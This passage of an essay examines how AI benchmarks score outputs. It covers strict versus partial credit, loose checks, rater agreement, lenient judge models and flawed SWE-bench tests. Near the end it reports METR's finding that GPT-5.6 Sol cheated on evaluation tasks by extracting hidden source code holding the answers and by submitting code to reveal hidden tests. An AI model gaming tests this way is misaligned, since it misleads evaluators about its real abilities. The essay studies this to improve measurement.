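A strict score therefore depends on how many conditions the prompts contain as well as on how good the model is. The model with a = 0.9 scores 73% on prompts with three conditions and 35% on prompts with ten. Partial credit gives it an average of 0.9 on both, but that average doesn't show how often a picture meets every condition.

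The prompts in Alexander's bet have six or seven conditions each. A model that met each condition 70% of the time would get a whole image right only about one time in ten. As the earlier calculation showed, it would still probably win the bet, because the ten attempts made up for most of the strictness about details.

### When conditions affect one another

The formula assumes that conditions are independent and equally hard. The human grades in *GenEval 2* allow a rough check, because people marked each condition separately on pictures from prompts with three to ten conditions. Kamath and colleagues give the share of conditions met and the share of prompts met in full. The middle column below uses a^m to predict the second share from the first, assuming the graded pictures were spread evenly over the eight prompt lengths.

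| Model, original prompts | Conditions met | Whole prompts, predicted | Whole prompts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 30.5% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 35.8% | 31.0% |

The study's best result came from Qwen-Image with longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. It met 85.3% of conditions but met every condition in only 35.8% of prompts, where the formula predicts 38.0%.

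The predictions are fairly close, probably in part because two errors partly offset each other. The first is that failures tend to occur together, which raises the share of perfect pictures above the prediction. If the sheep is missing, its colour and position are wrong as well, so three failures fall on one picture instead of being spread over several. The second is that some conditions are harder than others, which lowers the share. Qwen-Image's success rates, for example, are 99% for objects and 60% for positions. For a prompt with two objects and a position, the average chance per condition is 0.86, which predicts a 0.86³ or 0.64 chance of meeting all three. Multiplying the separate rates, 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60, gives only 0.59. The first effect seems to be larger for the weaker models in the table and the second for the stronger ones.

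The formula is much less accurate when conditions compete. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 text models on 200 writing tasks about Brazilian literature, each with one to four instructions that a program can check. Gemini 3 Flash Preview followed the instruction in every task that had only one, so a^m predicts a 100% success rate for any number of instructions. The model fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks with three or four.

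One reason is that the longer tasks also contain harder instructions. Across the 18 models, the average success rate for writing an exact number of words was 21.1%. The instructions can also interfere with each other, because adding a word with a required ending changes the word count. The size of the drop varied widely between models. GPT-5's score fell from 100% on the single-instruction tasks to 96.7% on the longest ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 85.7% to 46.7%. To check whether combining the instructions causes the failures, a tester can run each instruction as a separate task and compare the results with those from the combined task.

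### Steady progress that looks sudden

Strict grading can also make gradual improvement look like a breakthrough. Suppose three successive versions of a model meet each condition with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Partial credit rises by 20 percentage points each time, but on prompts with ten conditions, the strict score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

A small test exaggerates this further. With five such prompts and one attempt at each, the first version has a 0.5% chance of passing at least one prompt, the second 13% and the third 88%. The tester will probably record no passes for the first two versions and at least one for the third, and may conclude that the third has an ability the others lack.

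The results from *GenEval 2* show a milder form of the same pattern. From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the share of conditions met rose by 34 percentage points, and the share of prompts with every condition met rose by 12. From Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, both shares rose by 17 points.

This is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump in a strict score, but such a jump can be real. Suppose a model always meets nine conditions out of ten and always fails the tenth, which requires counting. If the next version can count, its strict score goes from 0 to 100%, while its partial credit goes from 90% to 100%. The model's ability to count changed abruptly, but the partial-credit score makes the improvement look small. Scoring each kind of condition separately would distinguish an abrupt change like this from gradual improvement, which neither total can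 do.

Another reply is that the jump can matter even when the skills behind it improved steadily. Someone who needs a diagram with ten correct labels can't do much with seven, so for that person the third version of the model is the first useful one. This seems right to me about usefulness, but it doesn't support claims that the model has begun to work in a new way.

### Two ways to average the conditions

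A grader can also use an average that drops more than the ordinary one after a single bad failure. *TIFA* uses ordinary partial credit, scoring a picture by the share of questions about it that a judge model answers as expected. It starts with two questions for most elements of a prompt, such as "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", and a second model filters out unreliable ones. An element that keeps both questions may therefore count twice as much as one that keeps a single question.

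Soft-TIFA, the scoring method for *GenEval 2*, asks exactly one question per condition. It also records how confident the judge model is, by taking the probability that the judge gives to the right answer instead of a plain yes or no. Kamath and colleagues combine the probabilities p₁ to p_N for a picture in two ways:

- arithmetic mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N
- geometric mean: (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

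They then average the results over all the prompts. To see the difference with the blue cup on a red book, suppose the judge gives 0.95 to each condition that a picture clearly meets, 0.05 to each one it clearly misses, and 0.5 to whether the turquoise cup is blue.

| Output | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blue cup on red book | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| B: turquoise cup on red book | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
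| C: blue cup beside red book | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| D: red cup on blue book | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.002 |

Outputs B and C each scored 80% under simple partial credit. The geometric mean gives them clearly different scores, because B has one doubtful condition and C has one that plainly failed.

The last column is the product of the judge's probabilities, which is the chance that the whole picture is right if those probabilities are accurate and the conditions are independent. The geometric mean takes the fifth root of that product to put prompts of different lengths on the same scale, so it doesn't estimate how many pictures are fully correct. People found that 31.0% of the pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met the whole prompt, but the model's geometric mean was 44.6 out of 100. Its arithmetic mean was 82.8, much closer to the 84.4% of conditions that people marked as met.

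The geometric mean still ranks pictures better than the arithmetic mean. Given one picture that people accepted in full and one that they didn't, it scores the accepted picture higher about 94.5% of the time. The figure is 93.0% for the arithmetic mean, 91.6% for the method from *TIFA*, and 92.4% for VQAScore, which gives the judge a single question about the whole prompt.

The geometric mean's weakness is that it depends heavily on how sure the judge is that a condition failed. If the judge gave the position in output C a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 0.76, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.53 to 0.24. Two judges could agree on which conditions were met and still produce quite different scores.

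*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses the geometric mean as its main measure and reports that its training method raised the score of a version of Qwen-Image by 11.4 points. That is a real improvement on this scale, but it doesn't mean 11 more pictures in every hundred were fully correct.

### GenOlympiad

The long prompts in *GenEval 2* are hard because they have many conditions. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) instead looked for single conditions that the best image models usually miss. One prompt asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun, and another asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The test has 801 prompts in nine categories, including physical consistency, readable text and scenes that contradict common sense.

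Each prompt comes with its own grading program, which Claude Opus 5 wrote under human instructions. The grading has four steps:

1. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero.
2. For 557 of the prompts, the program collects visual evidence for the hard questions. It draws a box around each die, for example, or extends the line of the compass needle. The judge checks whether each box or line is in the right place, and the program tries again if it isn't.
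3. Ordinary code does the rest, by counting the boxes, adding up the dice or testing whether the line from the needle crosses the sun.
4. The strict score gives credit only if the picture passes every hard question. The relaxed score gives each hard question a weight and adds up the weights of those it passes.

Prompts have 2.2 hard questions on average. A picture with the correct 23 dice but the wrong total gets no marks under the strict rule and some under the relaxed one. If the top faces are hard to see, a picture with the right number of dice gets no marks under either rule. The relaxed score is therefore stricter than ordinary partial credit, which would still give marks for the count.

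| Model | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT Image 2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT Image 2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 6.0 | 15.8 |

Nano Banana Pro (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image) has the highest scores of any image model. Second place goes to ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro on the strict score and to OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 on the relaxed one. The paper's introduction puts GPT Image 2.5 second without mentioning that Seedream is ahead on the strict score.

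The difference in strict scores is 0.2 points, or fewer than two prompts out of 801, which is too small to matter. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT Image 2.5 a second time, its strict score was 14.2 and its relaxed score was 29.3. Scores for single categories changed more than these overall scores. The strict score on diagrams, sheet music and other symbols fell from 20.5 to 13.5 between the two runs.

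Comparing a strict score with a relaxed one would be a much bigger mistake. GPT Image 1.5's relaxed score of 15.8 is higher than GPT Image 2.5's strict score, so comparing those two figures would make the older model look better, although the newer one scores about twice as high under either rule.

How the researchers chose the prompts also affects the ranking. They started with about 1,600 ideas and used five image models to remove the easy ones. They kept a prompt only if fewer than three of the five models got full marks and their average score was low. Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 2 and GPT Image 1.5 were among the five, but the three highest-scoring image models weren't. The researchers generated new pictures for the final results but acknowledge that the filter may still lower those five models' scores. This may explain some of the apparent progress from GPT Image 2 to GPT Image 2.5, since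 the test contains prompts that the older model had tended to fail.

### Withheld prompts and wrong grades

If the program can't place its boxes or lines after several tries, it leaves the prompt out of that model's score. This avoids a guess, but each model is then graded on a slightly different set of prompts. Weaker models had more prompts left out, with a correlation of −0.92 between the share left out and the strict score.

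Suppose a model passes 60 of 600 graded prompts, a score of 10%, and the program withholds another 200. If all the withheld pictures were wrong, the score on the full set would be 7.5%. Some may be correct, since dice that partly hide one another are hard to draw boxes around even in a correct picture. But if most are wrong, the published scores are too high for the weaker models and understate the gap between them and the leaders.

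To check the grading, Hu and colleagues had 41 people answer 365 of the questions, three people to a question, and took the majority answer. The program's answer matched the majority on 348 questions, or 95.3%. On 117 hard questions that needed boxes and lines as evidence, its answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time with the boxes and lines drawn.

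Most of the program's remaining mistakes lowered the models' scores. It failed 13 of the 187 questions that people passed, and passed four of the 178 that people failed. These are error rates for single questions, so a^m applies to the grader as well. If the program wrongly fails 7% of good answers, each independently, a perfect picture passes all four of its questions only about 75% of the time. The strict scores may therefore be somewhat too low, though the error rates probably differ between kinds of question.

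The test also shows that much of the difficulty is in working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts for GPT Image 2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the one about the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8, probably because the language model did the calculations and put the answers in the new prompts. Rewriting didn't help with spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, where the answer is harder to put into words. On those prompts, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 and the relaxed score barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3.

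### Strict and loose checks for text

The relaxed score in *GenOlympiad* allows missed conditions, whereas the loose score in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (IFEval) allows for differences in how a model presents its reply. IFEval uses 25 types of instruction, such as avoiding commas, writing everything in capital letters, staying under a word limit or ending with an exact phrase. Zhou and colleagues added one to three of these at random to a basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked every prompt by hand.

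The loose check tests the original reply and seven variants, made by removing the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. An instruction passes if any of the eight versions satisfies it, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.89% of the 541 prompts under the strict check and 79.30% under the loose one, a difference of 13 prompts. PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, scored 43.07% and 46.95%, respectively.

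Some of those extra passes are probably false. Zhou and colleagues remove the first line to skip introductions such as "Sure, here it is:". If the instruction was to avoid commas, this introduction breaks it, but the loose check removes the comma along with the line.

The loose check can also pass a prompt when no single version of the reply follows every instruction. Suppose a prompt asks for a title and fewer than 100 words, and the model writes 103 words, including a five-word title on the first line. The full reply has a title but is too long. Removing the first line brings it down to 98 words but also removes the title. The loose check still passes the prompt because each version satisfies one of the two instructions.

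### The loose check in 2026

Strict and loose checks are both still in use, and the choice between them can change which model ranks first. In the test by Bonás and colleagues, the loose check also allows for a missing first or last line and for formatting.

| Model | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 93.0% |
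| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5% | 84.0% |

Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, scores one point higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the strict check and six points lower under the loose one. Bonás and colleagues explain that the loose check helps models that add headings or other formatting to an otherwise correct reply. A person reading the reply may not mind a heading, but if the reply goes straight into a program that expects an exact format, the heading is an error and the strict score is the relevant one.

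Seven of the nine researchers work for Maritaca AI, the company that makes Sabiazinho-4. Their abstract compares its strict score of 87.0% with 73.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a gap of 13.5 points. Under the loose check, the gap is three points. They publish both sets of scores in the paper, but the abstract gives only the strict ones, which favour the company's model.

Even a reply that passes every check can be useless. Bonás and colleagues point out that a model could answer a request for an 80-word summary by writing the Portuguese word for "summary" 80 times. They therefore have a judge model rate each reply's coherence, which counts for one third of the final score, while following the instructions counts for two thirds. An incoherent reply that follows every instruction would still get 0.67. That penalty is sensible in an average, but a tester who wanted to know how many replies were usable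 would do better to fail any incoherent reply.

### Six figures from the same replies

Zhou and colleagues report four scores, because they apply strict and loose checks both to whole prompts and to single instructions. Later papers differ in which scores they report. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) report only strict scores, while *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version for 14 Indian languages, reports only loose ones. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) averages the strict and loose scores but reports prompt-level and instruction-level results separately.

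GPT-4's results from 2023 show how much this matters. All of these figures describe the same 541 replies.

| Score | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Whole prompts, strict | 76.9% |
| Whole prompts, average of strict and loose | 78.1% |
| Whole prompts, loose | 79.3% |
| Average of all four scores | 81.3% |
| Single instructions, strict | 83.6% |
| Single instructions, loose | 85.4% |

The gap between the scores for whole prompts and for single instructions is modest because the prompts contain only about 1.5 instructions each, or 834 in total. If each prompt had ten instructions and the success rate on each instruction stayed the same, a^m would give a strict score for whole prompts of about 17%.

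Differences of a few points are still large compared with the improvements that researchers report. The training method in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* raised the strict score for whole prompts by 2.22 points over ordinary training. Just switching to the loose check raised GPT-4's score by 2.41 points. Readers can therefore safely compare two papers only if both name the score they use, as *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) does by listing all four separately.

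Even naming the check doesn't always make clear what it does. The loose check that Zhou and colleagues describe removes formatting markers and whole lines. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* describes the loose check as one that ignores minor variations such as capital letters or extra spaces. Zhou and colleagues' version doesn't specifically ignore either, and a reply that breaks a rule about capital letters in the middle of a paragraph fails both the strict and the loose check.

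## Who grades, and how graders go wrong

A grader can misapply either a strict or a loose check, and the typical mistakes depend on who or what does the grading.

| Grader | What the grader has to go on | Result | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested party | the outputs, the model's name and a stake in the result | a claim of success or failure | close calls go the convenient way |
| Independent raters | the prompt and the output, ideally without the model's name | one verdict or score per rater | disagreement over vague words, missed details |
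| Program or object detector | the text of a reply, or the objects it can find in a picture | the same pass or fail every time | false fails for right outputs in an unexpected form |
| Judge model | the prompt and the output, sometimes with a reference answer | a verdict, a score or a probability | false passes |

### Grading one's own test

An interested party is anyone who gains from a particular result, as Alexander did when he declared that he had won his own bet. Wanting a pass may lead even an honest grader to accept a borderline image, such as one in which an astronaut is almost holding a fox.

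A less obvious problem arises when researchers recheck their model's failures but not its passes. Every error they correct then raises the score. The score can end up too high even if each correction is right, because any passes given by mistake still count.

A tester can reduce these risks by making the main choices before seeing any outputs and by letting other people grade. Bhatnagar (2026) did both in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* The study compares two ways of getting correct pictures from the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One trains the model further with a program that rewards correct pictures. The other draws 16 pictures from the ordinary model and lets an AI model pick the best. Bhatnagar fixed the number of pictures, the picking model and the main comparison before generating any test pictures. The plan is a time-stamped entry in a private repository, so outsiders have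 to take it partly on trust.

Three people who were not authors and didn't know the study's hypotheses then assigned 6,371 labels. Bhatnagar added this human grading after the planned analysis, when two automatic graders had disagreed, and therefore calls the first round exploratory.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who grade the same pictures independently will usually disagree about some of them. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pictures they grade the same way, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If both graders fail nearly every picture, they will agree on nearly all of them even if they never pass the same one.

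Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what the raters would reach if each kept the same pass rate but passed pictures at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters grade 100 pictures in a moderately hard test and another 100 in a very hard one.

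| | Moderately hard test | Very hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 2 |
| Both fail | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first rater passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater passes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the very hard test, each rater passes 7% of the pictures. By chance, both would pass a picture 0.07 × 0.07 of the time and both would fail it 0.93 × 0.93 of the time, so they would agree on about 87% of the pictures.

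Twelve of the pictures in that test got a pass from at least one rater, but both raters passed only two of them. This disagreement matters under a best-of-k rule, where one pass can decide a prompt, and it is hard to see in the 90% agreement figure. But a low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless, because the 88 pictures they both failed may really be bad.

Other measures extend the idea. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between scores of 0 and 0.5 counts for less than one between 0 and 1. It also uses Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle more than two raters, and *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) calculates it with the same formula as above.

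Lopsided labels are common. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images, two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the labels, but alpha was only 0.562. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people checked whether chatbots explicitly mentioned a relationship with the user, with 95.57% agreement and an alpha of 0.101. The formula for alpha implies that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement on the images and about 95% on the chatbots.

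Studies of whether pictures match their prompts report agreement between graders ranging from near-perfect to almost none. Two of Bhatnagar's labellers agreed on 98 of 100 pictures (kappa 0.95), and another pair agreed on 93 of 100 (kappa 0.84). The prompts asked for objects, counts, colours and positions, and the labellers worked from written rules.

*CROC* (2025), a study of automatic graders for images, reports how closely human raters agreed, measured by alpha. For hired online workers, alpha ranged from −0.05 to 0.656 across 26 batches, with a median of 0.404. Three in-house annotators reached 0.604 on part of the same material, and three annotators reached 0.957 on a separate set with human labels. One disputed prompt was 93 words long, and the researchers suspect that raters overlooked the disputed detail or gave it different weight.

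Agreement was lower still in *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tested whether pictures meet people's cultural expectations. Fleiss's kappa for how well the pictures matched their prompts ranged from 0.179 to 0.406 across countries, and a similar study had reported 0.07 to 0.17. These studies differed in both their raters and their questions, so they don't isolate the effect of either. Raters still seem likely to agree more readily about whether a picture has three apples than about whether a wedding looks right.

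### Rubrics, votes and hidden names

A rubric is a written list of what an output needs to earn a pass or a given number of points. It can settle disagreements between raters in advance, such as whether turquoise counts as blue. High agreement then means the raters applied the rule consistently, though the rule may be a poor reading of the prompt.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, wrote two kinds of rubric for university-level mathematical proofs. One imitates undergraduate course marking and calls for textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations. The other lets a proof omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. A short, correct proof could therefore lose marks under the course rubric but get full marks under the expert one. The human graders used the expert rubric and were told to give full credit for a valid proof that used a different approach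 from the reference solution.

Rubrics can also include instructions for when a grader isn't sure. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), graders had to call each proof correct or incorrect and justify the verdict in writing, but they could decline to grade a proof or mark the verdict as uncertain. They marked less than 3% of proofs as uncertain. With that option, Surge's graders could have marked the two disputed foxes as uncertain.

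Majority votes mainly remove careless mistakes. If each rater independently makes a mistake on 10% of pictures, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. But if the rubric is vague and 60% of all possible raters would pass a certain picture, a majority of three would pass it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68% of the time. The majority verdict hides this disagreement, so it helps to publish the count as well, which Surge didn't do for its five raters.

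Many studies save money by adding raters only when the first ones disagree. *AnimalFarm* used a third annotator for the 4.0% of images on which the first two differed. *EvalMuse-40K* increased the number of ratings from three to six when a picture's scores were at least two points apart. This is sensible on a small budget, but it can't catch a detail that all the original raters missed.

Hiding the model's name prevents raters from favouring a company they like or expecting a famous model to do well. Bhatnagar hid it and showed most of the pictures in random order. In the main comparison, the same person graded both pictures for a prompt, so a generous grader would be generous to both methods.

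*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) used a similar procedure to compare its system for correcting generated pictures with four alternatives. The 25 volunteers saw pictures labelled A and B, placed on the left or right at random, and could call a tie. They showed no statistically significant preference for or against EPIC's system in any comparison.

Neither study had a second group of raters who knew the models' names, so neither shows how much hiding the names changed the grades. Someone who uses an image model every day may recognise its style anyway. Still, hiding the names takes almost no effort, and it seems especially worthwhile when the raters work for a company with a stake in the result.

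### Programs and object detectors

A program needs an object detector to grade pictures. This is a model that draws a box or outline around each object it recognises and names the object. *GenEval* uses a detector to find and count the objects and CLIP to identify their colours.

Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) report in *DynEval* that detectors often misjudge artistic styles and other images that were rare or absent in their training data. This weakness matters for hand-written prompts because people often write them to get pictures that nobody has seen before. For example, a detector might well miss the raven in the bet because the raven is made of stained glass.

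Mun and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of EPIC's pictures that *GenEval*'s program had failed. GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them (83.7%) as meeting the requirements.

| Kind of prompt | Failed by *GenEval*'s program | Acceptable according to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects in two colours | 90 | 75 (83%) |
| One object in a given colour | 41 | 29 (71%) |
| Counting | 41 | 35 (85%) |
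| Position | 36 | 32 (89%) |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 (100%) |
| One object | 3 | 3 (100%) |

The program found no carrot in the picture for "a photo of a blue carrot", perhaps because the detector had learned that carrots are orange. It also counted two apples in a picture that GPT-5.5 accepted as showing three, and classified an apple that was supposed to be red as pink. The apple's colour could be a matter of opinion, like the colour of the basketball in the bet.

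Mun and colleagues point out that the 83.7% is not the share of right pictures that the program fails. The scores for each category imply that it graded about 2,200 pictures and passed nearly 2,000. If all those passes were correct, it wrongly failed about 9% of the right pictures. This would still be a serious error rate, because EPIC's true accuracy would be about 98%, not the 90% the program measured.

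But the audit covered only failures, so it couldn't find any false passes. If 5% of the program's passes were wrong, the corrected accuracy would be about 94%. The auditor is also a judge model, and the results below suggest that such models are often lenient. Mun and colleagues also had a reason to want a higher score, since two competing methods had scored about 96% on the same test, and they didn't audit those methods' failures. To their credit, they left the published scores unchanged. The audit is weaker evidence about EPIC's true score than about the program's errors. It is good evidence that the program makes many false fails, especially as people in the study by Kamath and colleagues also passed more pictures than the program did.

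EPIC has its own checking system, which is even stricter. Its detectors and other tools mark each requirement as satisfied, violated or uncertain, and it normally accepts a picture only when every requirement is marked satisfied. A second audit, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference, found that 91.7% of its "satisfied" verdicts were right, but that it confirmed only 61.8% of the requirements that the pictures met, and only 36.7% for actions and roles. If it checked three requirements independently at the average rate, it would confirm all three in only 24% of the pictures that met them. Missing satisfied requirements wastes computing time when the system is correcting pictures, but in a test it would greatly lower the score.

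Testers can check for such weaknesses in advance. Before using an object in a prompt, Bhatnagar checked whether two automatic graders could find it in at least 80% of real photographs. Six of the 58 objects with enough photographs failed this check. The graders also counted reliably up to five but not to six or seven, so none of the prompts asked for more than five objects.

### Judge models and pictures

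A judge model can read a prompt about almost anything, including the actions and styles that detectors handle badly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic metrics with human scores for 2,400 generated pictures. Some metrics question a model that can read images, while others measure how similar the picture is to the text or how attractive it is.

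They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a metric puts the pictures in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.77 for colour, 0.53 for counting and 0.43 for positions in three dimensions. A different metric came first in almost every category. CLIPScore, a popular metric based on CLIP, never came first and reached only 0.28 for colour. The pictures came from old image models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

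Rank correlation can't detect leniency. If a judge model scored every picture 20 points too high, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, but far too many pictures might pass. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared pass or fail verdicts with human ones, using prompts on which at least one of five image models had succeeded and at least one had failed. VQAScore, which shows a judge model the whole prompt, agreed with the human verdict 57.7% of the time when a score of 0.9 counted as a pass. On pictures containing text, it agreed less than 30% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

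Their own method agreed 67.4% of the time. If the prompt is for three dogs, the method has the judge model count the dogs in the picture, and a language model then compares the count with the prompt. Hayes and colleagues found that for some kinds of error, a judge model that had seen the prompt was more likely to mark the picture as matching it. Conwell and Ullman suspected the same weakness in people who had just read the word "helping". Judge models also tended to overlook distorted bodies, and sometimes explained them as optical illusions.

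Asking for visible evidence can also help, as the boxes and lines in *GenOlympiad* did, but 67.4% is still poor for a yes-or-no question. The prompts were deliberately hard and the judge models are now old, so a current model would probably do better.

Bhatnagar's results from November 2026 suggest that leniency is still a problem and can favour one side of a comparison. When people graded the pictures, they marked those from the further-trained model correct 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-of-16 pictures. The gap was almost twice as large when a detector graded the same pictures, and there was no gap when a judge model did.

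The detector resembled the program that had rewarded the further-trained model, and missed more of the other model's correct pictures. The judge model resembled the AI model that had picked the best of 16, and passed more of the mistakes in the pictures that model picked. A picture picked this way may be right, or it may contain an error that similar models tend to miss. Anyone running a best-of-k test should therefore avoid grading with the kind of model that chose the pictures.

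### Judge models and proofs

Mathematical proofs can be hard for a judge model to grade, even though a proof, unlike a picture, is either valid or not. The model has to find the mistake, and a weak proof can be well written.

In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, 48 experts graded proofs that five AI models had written for 272 problems, and seven judge models then graded the same proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, passed 90.2% of them, while the experts passed 67.7%, so it must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Other judges were less lenient. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on average, compared with up to 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. These models are no longer the best available, but Claude Opus 4.5 was a leading model less than a year ago, so leniency wasn't limited to weak judges.

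A reference solution helps a judge model grade proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge model without a reference solution or marking scheme overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points out of 7. Of the 20 largest disagreements between grading with and without this material, 80% involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental error. Marking schemes written by people worked best. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap judge models with a reference solution were as accurate as leading ones at pass or fail grading, which suggests that the solution leaves the judge less to work out itself.

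Judge models can also be too harsh. The 2025 study's grader sometimes gave almost no marks to a correct proof because the reply began with a failed attempt that human graders ignored. It also treated long parts of an argument as unproven because of a skipped trivial step or a mislabelled point. A tester who only corrects for leniency, such as by telling the judge to be strict, may therefore get more of these false fails.

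### When the test defines success too tightly

A grader can follow the rules perfectly and still be wrong if the rules don't match the task. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which a model must correct or extend real programs. The model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests, and its solution must pass all of them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

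- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the solution that weren't necessary. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something that the description didn't request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
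- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The extra tests impose unstated requirements, like a grader who insists that the farmer in the bet wear overalls when nobody had said so. Careful reading in advance doesn't find all such faults. Three experts reviewed every problem specifically to remove them when OpenAI put the set together in 2024, and some remained.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are likely to have more faulty tests than the rest. Even so, that is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If all of them were impossible and the others were sound, a perfect model would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

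GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the option from a later version of the software. A test that is too strict can therefore reward a model for having seen the answer. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later decided to audit that one too.

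### When the test leaves success open

In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others its early submissions included code to reveal the hidden tests.

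METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. The result depends almost entirely on how cheating is scored.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

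METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

Counting cheating as failure seems best if the question is whether the model can do the work. It may underestimate the model, though, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get the test to report a pass, which is a real ability but not the one the tasks were supposed to test.

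METR also thinks the exact wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The same problem can occur in a single-prompt test. If a model answers the strawberry question by running a program, someone who wanted to know whether it could count letters without help might call that cheating, while someone who wanted a correct answer wouldn't mind. The tester can avoid the dispute by saying in the prompt whether the model may use tools.

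## Using prompt tests to settle forecasts

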